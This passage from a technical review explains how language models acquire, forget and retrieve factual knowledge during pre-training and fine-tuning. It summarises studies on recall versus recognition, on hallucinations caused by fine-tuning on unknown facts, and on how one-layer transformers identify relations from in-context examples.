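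In another experiment, the model trained on biographies of eight groups of people, one group after another. It learned new groups more easily as training went on, as its attention improved, but it always forgot faster than it learned. Sometimes its performance on an old group rose again after the initial drop, even though it had not seen that group's biographies again, so at least some of the facts that seemed lost must still have been in the weights.

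### Single exposures in a real pre-training run

Large-scale pre-training mixes each fact with a huge amount of other text, so both learning and forgetting look more gradual. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured both by resuming the pre-training of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They added 120 passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the training data. After each update, they measured the log probability the model assigned to a phrase missing from a test sentence. Some test sentences repeated the passage word for word, some paraphrased it and some combined several of its statements.

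Each exposure raised the probability within a few steps. The probability then fell until the next exposure, but the gains accumulated over ten exposures spaced 100 steps apart. The gain was largest for the exact sentence and smallest for combined statements. After the last exposure, the share of the gain that remained fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the line they fit is logarithmic. In the 7-billion-parameter model, resumed after 500 billion tokens of pre-training, a tenfold increase in steps erased about a quarter of the original gain for a passage repeated word for word, and about a fifth for a passage paraphrased each time. Repeated passages produced larger gains at first, but by the end of the run the gains from repeated and paraphrased passages were about equal.

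Chang and colleagues infer that a fact must reappear before the model loses what it gained from earlier exposures, or the model won't learn it however long it trains. Reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 shortened the longest workable gap between exposures, because the model forgot each exposure faster, even though each had a larger effect.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but it gained no more after 1.5 trillion tokens of pre-training than after 170 billion. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, by contrast, new people became easier to learn over time. The larger model may have already formed its recall circuits by 170 billion tokens, leaving little room for improvement. An early version of the smaller model learned much less stably, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

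A later paper, *LMEnt* (2025), also reports that its models kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pre-training. It found that they learned the largest share in the final 20,000 steps and recalled frequent facts better.

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed 160 well-known facts through 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and the final model. The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after 25,000 steps, but needed 70,000 steps for facts whose answer is a person's name. By about that time, the right name was usually among its ten most likely answers, even when it wasn't first. This resembles the order in the synthetic experiments, where the model narrows down the possible answers before it picks out the right one. Unlike in those experiments, there was no single plateau for all facts. The attention heads that contributed to specific answers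 also appeared later than general ones and changed roles more often.

### Recall and recognition

So far, knowing a fact has meant being able to produce the answer. Models can also recognise a correct answer, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that the two abilities emerge at different times. They taught 150 invented facts to a small version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger version (11 to 14 billion) of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. Each fact came in ten wordings, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". After every pass through the data, they tested recall with a question ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?"). They tested recognition by asking whether a proposed answer was correct, and averaged the accuracy on right and wrong proposals, so guessing gives 50%.

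In all eight models, recognition developed before recall and could be well above chance while recall was still near zero. The gap closed with more training, except in the small Phi-4 model, and the training loss did not indicate when it opened or closed. During further training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. Testing only recall would therefore overstate how much of the fact the model had lost.

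Changing a fact had a different effect. After training on sentences with a new answer, the models produced the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The new sentences never said that the old answer was wrong.

These experiments add facts by fine-tuning models that already follow instructions, so they don't show the order during pre-training. Davidson and colleagues looked for the same gap in commercial models, using questions about stock market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The next table gives the averages over the three topics. The last column shows the recognition score a model would get if it recognised exactly the facts it can recall and guessed on the rest.

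| Model | Recall | Recognition | Expected from recall plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

The averages are almost exactly what guessing would produce, so they give no evidence of a separate ability to recognise facts. Some individual results do suggest one. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Its recognition score, the average of the last two figures, was 84%, compared with the 75% expected from recall and guessing alone.

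Evidence from pre-training itself points to a less regular order. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested 230 real facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, at 105 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. If the model used one stored copy of a fact for all formats, then once it could use the fact in one format, it should be able to use it in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of testable cases, the model still could not use the fact in the second format by the expected point. The figure was 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

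True-or-false judgements emerged late in this training run. Davidson and colleagues' models could already judge statements before they learned the new facts, whereas a model in pre-training also has to learn that task, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In both studies, recognising a fact required less knowledge than producing it. Apart from transfer to true-or-false judgements, which was easier, facts that OLMo could first use in a recognition format appeared on time in another format in only 3% to 42% of cases, compared with 40% to 90% for facts it could first produce as an answer.

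Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other OLMo and Gemma models for small sets of attention heads and MLP units that mattered for one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set reduced accuracy in the chosen format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format. The search rewarded sets with this selective effect, so the result shows that the formats can be separated but doesn't rule out that they share some components. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they recovered much of the lost accuracy and became more sensitive to switching off the sets for other formats.

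## Fine-tuning on obscure facts: how it suppresses what the model knows

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at using facts it has stored, even when every fine-tuning example is true and appeared in pre-training. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found that models fine-tuned on questions about obscure subjects answered fewer other questions correctly than models fine-tuned on questions about popular ones. They explain this with a one-layer transformer, in which fine-tuning on weakly stored facts can shift attention away from the names of all subjects.

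### How strongly a fact is stored

The model has orthogonal embeddings, a single attention head and no MLP, so the value matrix V stores all the facts. In pre-training, each fact is a sequence of three tokens, such as "Ada", "birthplace" and "Paris". Fine-tuning replaces the relation with a question token that the model has never seen. At first, this token gives no information about the answer, so the model depends on what Ada's own vector supports. Ghosal and colleagues define fact salience as the support it gives to the right answer:

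$$S(s,r,a) = x_a^\top V x_s$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_a$ are the embeddings of the subject and the answer.

Salience follows the same update rule as the memory we worked through by hand, scaled by the attention $\alpha$ on the subject. Each training step on the fact raises its salience by $\epsilon\,\alpha\,(1-p_a)$, where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate and $p_a$ is the probability the model assigns to the fact's answer. When a pre-training example pairs Ada with a different relation and answer, the step lowers the salience by $\epsilon\,\alpha\,p_a$. This decrease is tiny while the model still spreads its probability over a large vocabulary.

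Ghosal and colleagues prove that after one pass through the data, a fact shown n times has a salience of at least a constant times n. The proof assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits and that the subject doesn't appear too often with other relations. The limits on the weights prevent salience from growing in proportion to n indefinitely, so the theorem applies only to the early exposures, which may be the only ones a rare fact gets.

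### When the generic answer wins

When the model reads a subject s and a question token q, it gives the possible answers the scores

$$z = \alpha\,V x_s + (1-\alpha)\,V x_q$$

The question's contribution $Vx_q$ is the same for every subject, so it can only favour answers that are common for that relation. For a question about someone's occupation, one such answer might be "actor".

Suppose the question adds 1.5 to "actor", and we ask about two painters. Ben is obscure, and his vector adds 2 to "painter". Dora is famous, and hers adds 8. Attention scales all these numbers:

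| Attention on the name | "Actor" | "Painter", for Ben | "Painter", for Dora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

With half the attention on the name, the model gets both painters right. At 0.3, it calls Ben an actor and still gets Dora right. If d is the question's lead for the generic answer over the right one, the right answer wins only when

$$\alpha > \frac{d}{d+S}$$

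The threshold is 0.43 for Ben and 0.16 for Dora. (The main text of the paper gives a looser threshold, d/S, but the proof in its appendix leads to this one.)

The value matrix is the same in both rows of the table, so Ben's occupation is still stored even when the model gets it wrong. Ghosal and colleagues connect this with experiments in which a probe finds the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one.

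### How one question shifts attention for every subject

Fine-tuning changes $\alpha$ through two attention scores. The subject's score, $x_s^\top Z x_q$, is specific to one subject-question pair. The question's own score, $x_q^\top Z x_q$, is used in the calculation for every subject.

The direction of the change depends on which token would have helped more. Let f be the vector of the model's current probabilities. The relevance of each token is

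$$\rho_s = (x_a - f)^\top V x_s, \qquad \rho_q = (x_a - f)^\top V x_q$$

A token has high relevance if it supports the right answer more than it supports the answers the model currently expects. Since raising the subject's score moves attention from the question to the subject, the chain rule gives the gradient step

$$\Delta Z = \eta\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(\rho_s - \rho_q)\,\big(x_s x_q^\top - x_q x_q^\top\big)$$

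with step size $\eta$. If the question is more relevant than the subject, the step lowers that subject's score and raises the question's. The scores of other subjects stay the same because the embeddings are orthogonal, but their attention weights still fall because they compete with the same question score. Many small steps can add up, since each trained subject's own score falls only on its own examples while the question's score rises on all of them. A total rise of 0.85 in the question's score takes the attention on an untrained subject from 0.5 to 0.3, which is enough to lose Ben's occupation.

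Low salience makes such a step more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the fine-tuning data include an obscure actor whose vector adds only 0.5 to "actor" and nothing to other answers. If p is the current probability of "actor", then

$$\rho_s-\rho_q = (1-p)(0.5-1.5)$$

which is negative, so the step lowers attention to names. For a famous actor with a salience of 8, the difference is 6.5(1 − p), and the step raises attention. An obscure painter would also raise it, because there the question supports a wrong answer. In this example, the harmful training questions are those that the generic answer gets right and the subject's own vector barely supports.

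The theorem gives the direction of a single attention step. Fine-tuning also changes the value matrix, and Ghosal and colleagues don't prove that a full run must end below the threshold for any particular fact. They do prove that some attention weights suppress facts even if the value matrix stays the same.

### Popular and obscure facts in experiments

Ghosal and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation with the same three-token facts. Some subjects appeared far more often than others in pre-training, following a power law. Before fine-tuning, the model could complete all the facts in their original form. Fine-tuning on the most popular subjects gave about 10% higher accuracy on held-out questions than fine-tuning on the least popular ones. The gap was larger when subject popularity was more uneven, and smaller with longer pre-training. Both results fit the idea that the facts differed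 in strength, even though the model had learned all of them.

The experiments on large language models used three relations from PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. They included only questions with the most common answer for each relation, which were "USA" for country, "soccer" for sport and "actor" for occupation. These questions were split into a popular and an obscure half, using a popularity score based on Wikipedia. Matty Blair, a footballer with a score of 50,643, was in the popular half, and Patrick Edema, with a score of 46, was in the obscure half. Both halves taught the same relations and answers. The test questions had other answers, so a model that always answered "soccer" would get none of the sport questions right.

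The model answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly after fine-tuning on the popular half and 37.4% after fine-tuning on the obscure half, compared with 20.1% when it was only prompted. The obscure questions still taught it something useful, probably the answer format, but less than the popular ones did. The experiment also meets the conditions under which the one-layer model predicts harm, because the generic answer is right in every fine-tuning example.

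The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap between them widened as less popular questions were added. This agrees with the thresholds, because a model can still recall strongly stored facts after a loss of attention that stops it recalling weakly stored ones. The result also rules out the explanation that fine-tuning works best when the training and test subjects are equally well known.

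Ghosal and colleagues then measured attention in Llama-2-7B. For each head, they took the largest attention weight on any token of the subject's name, then averaged these weights over the heads in a layer and over the test questions. The model trained on popular facts attended more to the names. This matches the prediction, but it doesn't show that lower attention caused the errors.

Fine-tuning on the popular half of ordinary question sets again worked better than fine-tuning on the obscure half, by about 6 percentage points on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from Wikidata. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-2-7B scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half, 55.6% after the less familiar half and 58.8% after all the questions. MMLU questions counted as familiar if the pre-trained model had a low loss on them, which may also reflect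 how easy they are.

Fine-tuning on a random half of the short-answer questions gave only slightly worse results than fine-tuning on the popular half. This also fits the theory, because strongly stored facts raise attention to names and can offset the effect of weakly stored ones. But popular subjects also tend to appear in more wordings during pre-training, so their advantage may come partly from that variety.

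### Weakly stored facts and absent ones

An obscure fact can be weakly stored or missing altogether. To tell these cases apart, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, every question 170 times before fine-tuning. They used ten different prompts, each with four example questions. For each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer, found by taking the most likely token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then fine-tuned separate models on equal numbers of facts from each of four categories:

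| Facts used for fine-tuning | Right answers before fine-tuning | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer with every prompt | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | Top answer with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | Only among sampled answers | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
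| Unknown | Never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Long fine-tuning on weakly known facts noticeably reduced the model's recall of what it already knew, but fine-tuning on unknown facts reduced it much more. After 50 passes through the unknown facts, the model failed on almost half of the facts it had previously answered correctly with every prompt.

The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts slowly. When Gekhman and colleagues trained on a mix of known and unknown facts and stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, the model had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference at that point, but a large difference after 50 passes. Training for too long doesn't explain Ghosal and colleagues' results so easily, since they tuned the stopping point separately for each dataset and still found a gap.

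The harm also spread to seven relations absent from the fine-tuning data. In a linear fit, learning all the known facts raised accuracy on these relations by 3.2 points, while learning all the unknown ones lowered it by 3.0 points. In the one-layer model, each relation has its own orthogonal question token, so an attention step on one relation can't affect another. But real questions share words, and often end with the same ones.

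Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi followed individual facts through fine-tuning in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (January 2026). They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identifiers of medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term's identifier if at least one of 50 answers sampled before fine-tuning was right.

Of 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms, the model got 2.8% right at the start and 71.9% after 20 epochs. It learned terms with latent knowledge in 2.9 epochs on average, and the rest in 11.4. The hazard ratio was 2.6, meaning that among terms not yet learned, those with latent knowledge were about 2.6 times as likely to be learned in a given epoch. The ratio changed during training, so 2.6 is an average.

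The frequency of a term's identifier predicted how quickly the model learned the term, but the term's own frequency in medical papers did not. We would expect this if salience comes from seeing subject and answer together, since a paper can mention ataxia many times without giving its identifier. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi didn't measure how often terms and their identifiers appeared together, so this evidence is indirect.

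A second test of held-out facts used terms from another catalogue, the Gene Ontology. During fine-tuning on 400 terms, the model at some point gave the right identifier for only 22 (5.8%) of the 379 other terms it had previously got wrong. These gains came mostly from the roughly 40 held-out terms with latent knowledge, for which the hazard ratio was 13.67, although with so few gains the true value could lie anywhere from about 4 to 43. Fine-tuning therefore brought out some weakly stored facts without training on them, but almost no facts that the model had never produced before.

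The same training made the model fail at least once on 24 of the 43 Gene Ontology terms it had known at the start. Including a term in the training data lowered the risk of such a failure by about 90%. Latent knowledge of a term did not detectably lower this risk, but 43 terms are too few to rule out an effect.

### Lost attention or overlapping names

Later experiments tested whether attention causes the harm. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the biographies of 2,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. In some runs, they changed the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as college major, so that they were about people the model had never seen. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half.

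Attention to people's names fell along with accuracy, and the mix of examples within the attribute mattered most. Accuracy declined slowly at first as the share of unknown people rose, as long as the training data still contained known people's majors. When all the majors belonged to unknown people, even a small number did severe damage. This agrees with the shared question score in the one-layer model, where a strongly stored fact can reverse the effect of a weak one only if both use the same question.

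The harm also depended more on a question's wording than on its meaning. When Dang and colleagues trained a model on a reasoning task about unknown people, accuracy fell by 16.6% on a task with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on one with different wording but the same meaning. The shared attention score in the one-layer model is likewise assigned to the question's tokens.

To intervene on attention, they added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before fine-tuning. Accuracy recovered substantially on the affected attribute and on real questions from Wikidata. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the subject's name fell further than it had without the penalty. The penalty also restricts what attention passes on, so the recovery may not have come from the attention weights.

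Changing the order of the data also worked. Dang and colleagues trained first on unknown people and then on known ones, who made up the last 20% of the examples. The model did almost as well on questions about the invented people as one trained only on known people, and clearly better than one trained on the same mixture in random order. Its attention to names also recovered. The benefit extended to attributes that the final examples didn't cover, so it didn't come only from repeating particular facts. Ghosal and colleagues had instead suggested training on obscure facts after popular ones.

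Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, give a different explanation for absent facts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 well-known and 8,000 unknown facts while letting only some of the weights change:

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| MLPs only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
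| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Nearly all the damage from training on unknown facts appeared when the MLPs could change, and the one-layer theory has no MLP. If the damage came mainly from attention shifting away from names, training only the attention weights should have caused much of it.

Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names like "Bergadena", and others had random codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while a million codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, replacing parts of the realistic names with pieces of code reduced the damage step by step, from 10.3 points to 2.1 for pure codes. The attention theory predicts no such difference, because the model had no stored fact about either kind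 of place and the question was the same. The associative memory described earlier does predict it, because the vectors of realistic names overlap more with those of real places. (Zucchet and colleagues found similar damage from learning new people.)

Both explanations can be right. Half of the examples in Kaplan and colleagues' first experiment were well-known facts about the same relations, and such facts largely protected attention in Dang and colleagues' experiments. The remaining damage would then come from writing new facts into the MLPs. When a fact is already stored, fine-tuning has less to write, so a shift in attention could account for more of the harm. None of these experiments separates the two mechanisms for weakly stored facts.

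### Choosing fine-tuning facts by familiarity

Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest using the best-known facts, but Gekhman and colleagues got their best overall result from facts that the model answered correctly with only some prompts. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar pattern with five levels of familiarity. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,920 facts from one level at a time and averaged its accuracy over test facts from all five:

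| How often the model completed the fact correctly before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning on such facts |
|---|---|
| Never | 45.5% |
| Up to 25% of the time | 52.7% |
| 25% to 50% | 57.5% |
| 50% to 75% | 55.2% |
| Over 75% | 53.9% |

The middle level was also best for the 70-billion-parameter model. The choice of level mattered less with smaller datasets, and all the models did best with only 240 examples.

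Training on the best-known facts was a poor way to help the model with facts it barely knew. On test facts that LLaMA-3-8B had completed correctly up to a quarter of the time, it scored 40.1% after training on similar facts but only 24.3% after training on the best-known ones. Kaplan and colleagues report a stronger effect. Their model answered about 15% of weakly known questions correctly before fine-tuning, 4 or 5% after training only on highly known facts, and about 14% after training on a mixture of highly known and unknown facts.

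These results seem to contradict Ghosal and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on popular facts helps most with less popular ones, but the studies made different comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues compared the more and less popular halves of a dataset. The popular half probably contains plenty of both highly known and maybe known facts, since these made up 24% and 23% of the EntityQuestions facts that Gekhman and colleagues sorted. Popularity is also only a rough measure of familiarity.

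The one-layer formula suggests why a model might learn less from the best-known facts. Each training update to attention contains the factor 1 − p, which is close to zero when the model is already confident of the right answer. Training on a moderately well-known fact can still favour attention to the name, and there is more error to correct. But this can't explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that training on highly known facts made the weakest ones harder to recall.

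Newer experiments have applied the idea to longer answers. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* found that models often became most accurate when the training text matched what they already believed, even if that text contained more errors. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrote the answers in an instruction dataset so that they kept different shares of claims the model already knew. They treated a claim as known if the model could recall it in reply to several different questions. Each version had the same prompts and the same 302 examples of refusing to answer. They then asked the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B models for biographies of 500 people:

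| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Share of claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Training only on known claims made the biographies more accurate, but the model declined to write many of them and produced fewer true statements in total. Part of the improvement therefore came from learning when not to answer. Accuracy was almost the same whether half or none of the training claims were known, so partly cleaning up the data would have achieved little here.

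Gekhman and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% after 50 passes, so the new labels also prevented the damage from long training.

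The case for fine-tuning on popular facts applies only when the training keeps their answers the same. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that replacing a popular fact with a new one caused more errors in related facts than replacing a rare one did. In all three models tested, replacing a popular fact also changed attention to connected subjects more.

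## Fine-tuning a model to work out which relation is being asked for

The fine-tuning questions in the earlier sections name their relation, as in "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", but people often leave it out. Given "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie →", a model has to use stored facts both to work out from the two examples that the prompt is about nationality and to recall Curie's. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies how a one-layer transformer that already stores the facts can learn to do this.

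### A prompt with two tempting wrong readings

Four invented people are enough to show the difficulty:

| Person | Born in | Works in | Studied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Paris | Tokyo | Paris |
| Ben | Tokyo | Paris | Lima |
| Farah | Cairo | Lima | Tokyo |
| Gus | Lima | Cairo | Cairo |

Suppose the prompt is "Ada, Paris, Ben, Tokyo, Farah", followed by an end marker. Only birthplace fits both examples, so the answer is Cairo, where Farah was born. Ada works in Tokyo and Ben works in Paris, so workplace connects the same people and cities but in the wrong pairs. Huang and colleagues call this a confusing relation. They call place of study a mismatched relation, because Ada studied in Paris, as in the first example, and Farah studied in Tokyo, which is in the prompt only as Ben's birthplace.

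In their setup, as in this table, no two people have the same answer under the same relation, and no two relations give the same answer for more than one person. Two examples therefore never fit more than one relation.

### An MLP that completes any triple

Huang and colleagues construct the MLP by hand and keep it frozen. Given any two members of a fact triple, it returns the third. It has three hidden units for each person-city pair. For Ada and Tokyo, one unit responds to "Ada" and "workplace" and adds Tokyo to the output. Another responds to "Ada" and "Tokyo" and adds workplace, and the third responds to "Tokyo" and "workplace" and adds Ada.

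Each unit squares its input, where the MLPs described earlier use ReLU. A unit that receives both of its vectors contributes 4, and one that receives only one of them contributes 1. The right item scores 4 and no other item scores more than 2. (This design uses orthogonal embeddings and is larger than it has to be, given the MLP capacities that Nichani and colleagues proved.)

The model then answers in two steps. In the first, attention from the end marker mixes the vectors in the prompt, the MLP receives the mixture, and the model outputs the relation with the highest score, "birthplace". This relation joins the prompt as a new token. In the second step, attention from the new token picks out Farah, while the residual connection carries the token's own vector, "birthplace", past attention. The MLP receives Farah and birthplace together and returns Cairo. Fine-tuning trains the model on the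 correct output for both steps.

Fine-tuning changes only the part of attention that depends on position, which has six numbers for the first step and seven for the second. The model can learn to attend more to the first token than to the third, but it can't treat Ada differently from Ben. Anything it learns therefore applies equally to people who never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Ghosal and colleagues' model was much less restricted, because its attention could change for each subject.

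### Why equal attention leaves a tie

Let $v_1$ to $v_5$ be the attention on Ada, Paris, Ben, Tokyo and Farah. With this MLP, a relation's score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} v_i^2 + 2\sum_{\text{matches}} v_{\text{person}}\,v_{\text{city}}$$

where a match is any person and city in the prompt that the relation connects. These are the scores for three ways of dividing the attention:

| Attention on Ada, Paris, Ben, Tokyo, Farah | Birthplace | Workplace | Place of study |
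|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 each, and 1/6 on the end marker | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 | 0.556 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before fine-tuning, all three relations are tied. The prompt doesn't include Farah's birthplace, so attention on her can only create matches for wrong relations. Moving attention away from her removes the match between Farah and Tokyo, so place of study falls behind.

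Workplace is still tied with birthplace because attention adds the vectors together. The sum of Ada, Paris, Ben and Tokyo is the same whichever person belongs with whichever city. Unequal weights can preserve the pairing. The lead of birthplace over workplace is

$$2(v_1-v_3)(v_2-v_4)$$

which is positive only if the person who gets more attention is paired with the city that gets more. For a given total difference between the two pairs, the product is largest when its factors are equal. Training therefore pulls the weights within each pair together while keeping the two pairs apart. Huang and colleagues call the result pairwise attention.

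The imbalance can also go too far. If all the attention went to Ada and Paris, place of study would fit as well as birthplace, and Ben's example would be wasted. From the formula, the right relation's lead over its closest rival is largest when one pair gets exactly twice as much attention as the other, as in the last row. (The appendix to the proof gives a slightly different ratio because it drops a squared term, but this doesn't affect the pattern.)

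### How training breaks the tie

Huang and colleagues first prove this for three people, three cities and all six ways of matching them. All attention weights start equal, so the gradients for the two examples are equal and ordinary gradient descent never favours either. It converges to the solution in the middle row of the table, where the model gives the right relation and the confusing one almost half its probability each.

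That point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss would fall if attention moved towards either pair. A small random change to the weights is enough to break the symmetry. With high probability, gradient descent then leaves the saddle and converges to pairwise attention, and which example gets more weight is random.

Confusing the relations can change the final answer when there are more than three people, but not when there are only three, because the third person then gets the one remaining city either way. If the model took the example prompt to be about workplaces, it would answer Lima for Farah.

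For any larger number of people n, the proof uses a different schedule, with one large gradient step, a small random change and then a series of smaller steps. The model also divides its scores by a low temperature before the softmax, which magnifies small differences. At a temperature of 0.01, a score 0.05 higher makes one relation about 150 times as likely as another. Attention can therefore stay close to one sixth on every token and favour one example only slightly. Unlike in the three-person case, the weights within each pair don't have to become exactly equal.

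Under these conditions, the fine-tuned model gives the final answer with at least 99% accuracy on every possible prompt, with high probability over the training data and the random change. The number of fine-tuning sequences required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. It grows because the temperature has to fall in proportion to 1/log n to keep the many unlikely relations from adding up to a large share of the probability.

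In experiments with the hand-built MLP, eight fine-tuning sequences were often enough to identify the relation with high accuracy, and the second step was always perfect. Other fine-tuning experiments used thousands of questions, but those models had to learn much more. Here the facts are already in a form the MLP can use, and training has to find only thirteen numbers.

The theorem also assumes that at least a fixed share of prompts have a confusing relation and at least a fixed share have a mismatched one. Huang and colleagues chose this as the hardest case. It requires the number of relations to grow at least in proportion to the number of people, because one relation can swap the answers of at most n of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people. Most real datasets instead have many subjects and few relations. If there were no confusing relations, equal attention on the two examples would already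 be enough.

### Writing down the relation

The intermediate step matters in this model. Suppose it had to answer straight after the end marker. In the three-person case, every person is connected with every city by some relation, so each person's vector supports all three cities equally. Their scores are

$$v_1^2+v_3^2+v_5^2$$

for each city, however the model divides its attention. Its accuracy can't exceed one third.

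Huang and colleagues prove this limit only for three people, all six relations and this MLP. A deeper model might find the relation in one layer and the answer in a later one, without writing out the relation. In a single-layer model, writing out the relation allows a second lookup in the MLP, much as writing out intermediate answers did for the multi-step questions that Ravfogel and colleagues studied.

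### A pretrained MLP in place of the hand-built one

The hand-built MLP is the strongest assumption, so Huang and colleagues also pre-trained a one-layer transformer, including its MLP, to predict the missing member of a triple from the other two. They then froze the MLP and fine-tuned the whole key-query matrix, so attention could depend on the tokens as well as their positions. The pairwise pattern appeared again with both two and three examples in the prompt. In the second step, some attention also went to the end marker. Huang and colleagues think this adjusts the balance between Farah's vector and the relation's, because the marker carries no information.

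These runs support the predicted pattern but are weaker evidence about accuracy. The run with two examples used 8 subjects and 64 relations, but two examples can distinguish at most 56 relations among 8 subjects, so some prompts must have fit more than one relation. The pre-training also taught the model every direction of every fact, including how to find a relation from a subject and an answer. Ordinary text contains few exercises of that kind, and nobody has extended the proof to a model that learned its facts from such text.

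### When each answer reveals its relation

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, studied a similar task, but their model had to learn the facts itself. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that each described one of 256 subjects. Eighty "grammar" tokens separated the subject from each answer, and their statistical pattern indicated one of eight relations.

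In pre-training, the model learned the facts as in the experiments with invented biographies, first learning which answers belong to each relation and then the individual answers. But when example pairs replaced the grammar, as in "Niagara Falls, Canada, Colosseum, Italy, Parthenon", its accuracy was close to zero. The model could identify the relation from the wording of a sentence but not from other subjects' answers. Its pre-training data had never required it to use other subjects' answers, because each sequence was about a single subject. Large language models may do better without fine-tuning, since the web contains many lists and tables of such pairs.

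Fine-tuning on example pairs about 128 of the subjects taught the model to answer for the other 128. Fine-tuning also worked when the sequences still had one to five grammar tokens between subject and answer, too few to indicate the relation reliably. The test prompts had none, so the model generalized to a format it had not been trained on. The two kinds of fine-tuning needed similar numbers of subjects.

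After fine-tuning, the model's second attention layer produced similar vectors for prompts about the same relation, whatever their subjects. More examples made the vectors for different relations easier to tell apart. When Vasudeva and colleagues mixed in the average vector for another relation, the model's output moved towards that relation's answer for the same subject. This suggests that the model uses these vectors to choose the relation.

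The relations in this study have separate sets of answers, which makes the task easier than Huang and colleagues' version. "Canada" indicates a country whatever subject it is paired with, so the model doesn't need to keep track of the pairing. To show how this can work, Vasudeva and colleagues construct a one-layer model without an MLP. One attention head reads "Canada" and "Italy" and adds 1 to the score of every country. Another reads "Parthenon" and subtracts 1 from the score of every answer that isn't an attribute of the Parthenon. Greece scores 1, other countries and the Parthenon's other attributes score 0, and everything else scores −1. This is close to the two-list method that Nichani and colleagues found, except that the subject's list is used to rule answers out.

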